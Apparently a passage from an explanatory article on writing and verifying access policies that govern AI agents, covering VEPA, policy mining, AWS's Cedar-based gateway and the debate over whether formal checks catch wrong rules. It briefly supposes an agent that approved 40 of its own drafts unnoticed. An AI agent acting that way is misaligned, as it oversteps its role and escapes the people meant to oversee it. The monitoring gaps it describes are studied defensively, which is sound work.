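Replaying recorded calls is better at catching rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. An edit that allows too much blocks nothing, so a list of blocked calls would be empty. The log may also contain behaviour that the owner wants to stop. Suppose agent 7 approved 40 of its own drafts before anyone noticed. A model that drafts rules from this log might treat self-approval as normal. If somebody then proposes the correct forbid rule, the replay will show 40 blocked approvals, and the reviewer has to recognise that the rule should block them.

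### VEPA and rules that evolve

Greenlight leaves each change to a person. VEPA, a research system from Google and the University of North Carolina, starts with an empty rule set and updates it automatically from feedback about earlier decisions.

In *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a language model first converts each agent action into a record with eight fields, including the actor, data, recipient and authorization status. Each rule lists conditions on these fields and a decision to allow or refuse. After every batch of actions, the system receives the correct decision for some of them, and a stronger model proposes edits to the rules.

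An ordinary program then verifies each proposal. It checks that the rules use only declared fields and values, and that no two rules give opposite decisions on any possible action. For payments, a conflict might look like this:

```
rule 1:     allow approval   when the payment is small
rule 2:     refuse approval  when the supplier is new
conflict:   a small payment to a new supplier
```

The verifier rejects the policy and returns the conflicting pair, so the model could limit the first rule to known suppliers. Cedar would accept both rules and apply the prohibition where they conflict. VEPA requires the model to choose an outcome for every overlap, but the verifier can't check whether the model chose correctly. If the model swapped "allow" and "refuse" in every rule, the policy would still be free of conflicts.

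VEPA tries up to 30 edits per update to find a policy that corrects past mistakes without changing decisions that were already right. A new rule takes effect only once enough labelled cases support it. With the default settings, a rule needs 13 supporting cases if no case contradicts it, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do.

This threshold is fairly lenient. It requires the median estimate of a rule's error rate to be at most 5%, so the probability that the true rate is above 5% can be almost one half. By the same formula, requiring 95% confidence would take 58 supporting cases and no contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues note that an operator can set a stricter threshold for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them, which would make sense for payments.

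The researchers tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded cases from three collections of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. They reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and here give equal weight to "allow" and "refuse" decisions. By the final round, VEPA scored 0.81 on one collection of safety cases and 0.76 on a collection about agents' use of tools, ahead of the strongest rival by 0.02 and 0.09. On a mixture of all three, VEPA scored 0.86, while two guardrails that store lessons as text for a language model to apply scored 0.80 and 0.78. When the researchers deliberately reversed a tenth of the feedback, VEPA scored 0.81 and these two scored 0.76 and 0.77.

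These scores cover only actions to which an active rule applied. By the final round, that was about 80% to 89% of new actions, depending on the collection. The rest need a fallback, such as a language model's judgement, which the guarantees don't cover.

When the researchers let the model's edits take effect without verification, the score fell by 0.13, compared with 0.03 when they removed the requirement for supporting cases. This is good evidence that a formal check improves machine-written rules, but the test counted an action that no rule covered as a mistake, so the drop includes both wrong decisions and missing ones.

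The scores also show that the policy made many wrong decisions even though every active rule had passed verification. Some of these errors may come from the model that fills in the eight fields, which has the same weakness as FAVA's extraction of rules from text. Others come from rules that are valid but wrong. VEPA doesn't prove invariants, so it couldn't guarantee (C) even after thousands of correct examples.

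### Inferring a policy from past decisions

Policy mining tries to recover a set of rules from records of who may access what. More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, tested how well Google's Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT do this. They generated random users and resources with attributes, wrote a baseline policy, and computed every resulting permission. They gave each model the permissions and attributes, had it produce the rules, and compared its decisions with the baseline's.

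For small systems, the models found compact and valid policies. As the number of users and resources grew, the policies became less accurate and much longer than necessary, and a larger share of the access they granted was access the baseline denied. The tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may handle large systems better. The tests also used random data and left out conditions such as the time of day, so real policies could be easier or harder.

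Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had found the intended rule. More and Sural illustrate their data with two users and two resources:

```
user 1:   department A, role X       may access resource 1 only
user 2:   department B, role Y       may access resource 2 only
resource 1:   type A, level 1
resource 2:   type B, level 2
```

User 1's permission might depend on the user's department, role or both, and on the resource's type, level or both. That makes nine possible rules, all of which reproduce the permission exactly. They give different results for a new employee who, for example, works in department A with role Y. More data would rule out some of the nine, but only if it included such combinations.

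Mining also copies existing mistakes, because its formal goal is a policy that permits exactly the recorded accesses. If administrators have granted too much access in the past, as studies of human configuration errors suggest, a perfectly mined policy will grant it too.

### The case for adopting machine-written policies

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argues that people can't check agents as fast as the agents work. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, reports Garman's example of an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step, which completes 1,000 steps without an error only about 35% of the time. If errors are independent, the figure is 37%. A monitor outside the agent can stop an error that breaks a rule, however many steps the agent takes.

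Somebody still has to write the rules, and having a model draft them saves the most work at this step. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company that plans to use Greenlight, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. AWS says formal verification lets a five-person startup release software with the confidence of a much larger team.

VEPA's test without the verifier supports part of this case, because machine-written rules were better with the checks than without them. Solvers also find errors that people overlook, such as an added condition that widens a permission. Relying on people instead is hardly safe, since they also write faulty rules and approve many harmful actions when an agent asks for permission.

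### The case that the risk moves into the specification

Dickson objects that a mathematical proof can show that a rulebook is consistent without showing that it is right. He says most companies' policies exist in binders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or as exceptions nobody wrote down. A model can't translate an exception that isn't in its input, and a solver won't detect the omission.

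Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director quoted in the same article, adds that security, legal, communications and finance departments must first agree on the rules. Finance can set a refund limit, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it.

Garman's arithmetic also applies to the drafts. If a model misreads one rule in 1,000, independently each time, a set of 1,000 rules has a 37% chance of containing no misreading. A monitor then applies each misread rule to every matching call until somebody notices the error, though this consistency makes the error easier to reproduce and correct.

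Whether anybody notices a wrong rule depends on who reads it. AWS says that auditors without a technical background can understand Cedar, and Cedar's short examples are fairly readable. The Dogwood rule for the $50,000 cap is harder to read because it introduces variables for the total, each amount and each point in time, and adds up matching events inside nested brackets. A compliance officer could check the English sentence but might have to trust the translation. AWS gives no figures on how often reviewers catch a mistranslation.

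The evidence supports both positions because they concern different errors. The checks reduce the number of malformed and conflicting rules, but the published results don't show that they make rules match an owner's intentions. The checks are therefore worth using, but passing them is not enough reason to approve a draft. Dickson recommends running new rules in log-only mode first, giving each rule a named owner, and checking the assumptions behind every "verified" result. He would also keep a person involved in any irreversible action until the rules have proved reliable.

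The invariants also need an independent author. If one model reads "Preparers and approvers may cancel payments" and writes both the rule and its test, it may make the same mistake twice. The rule and the test would then each require an agent to hold both roles, and the solver would confirm that they agree. Someone who hasn't seen the draft could instead list a few requests that the policy must allow and a few that it must refuse. The first list would include a request from an agent holding only the Preparer role to cancel an unsent payment, which the faulty rule would refuse.
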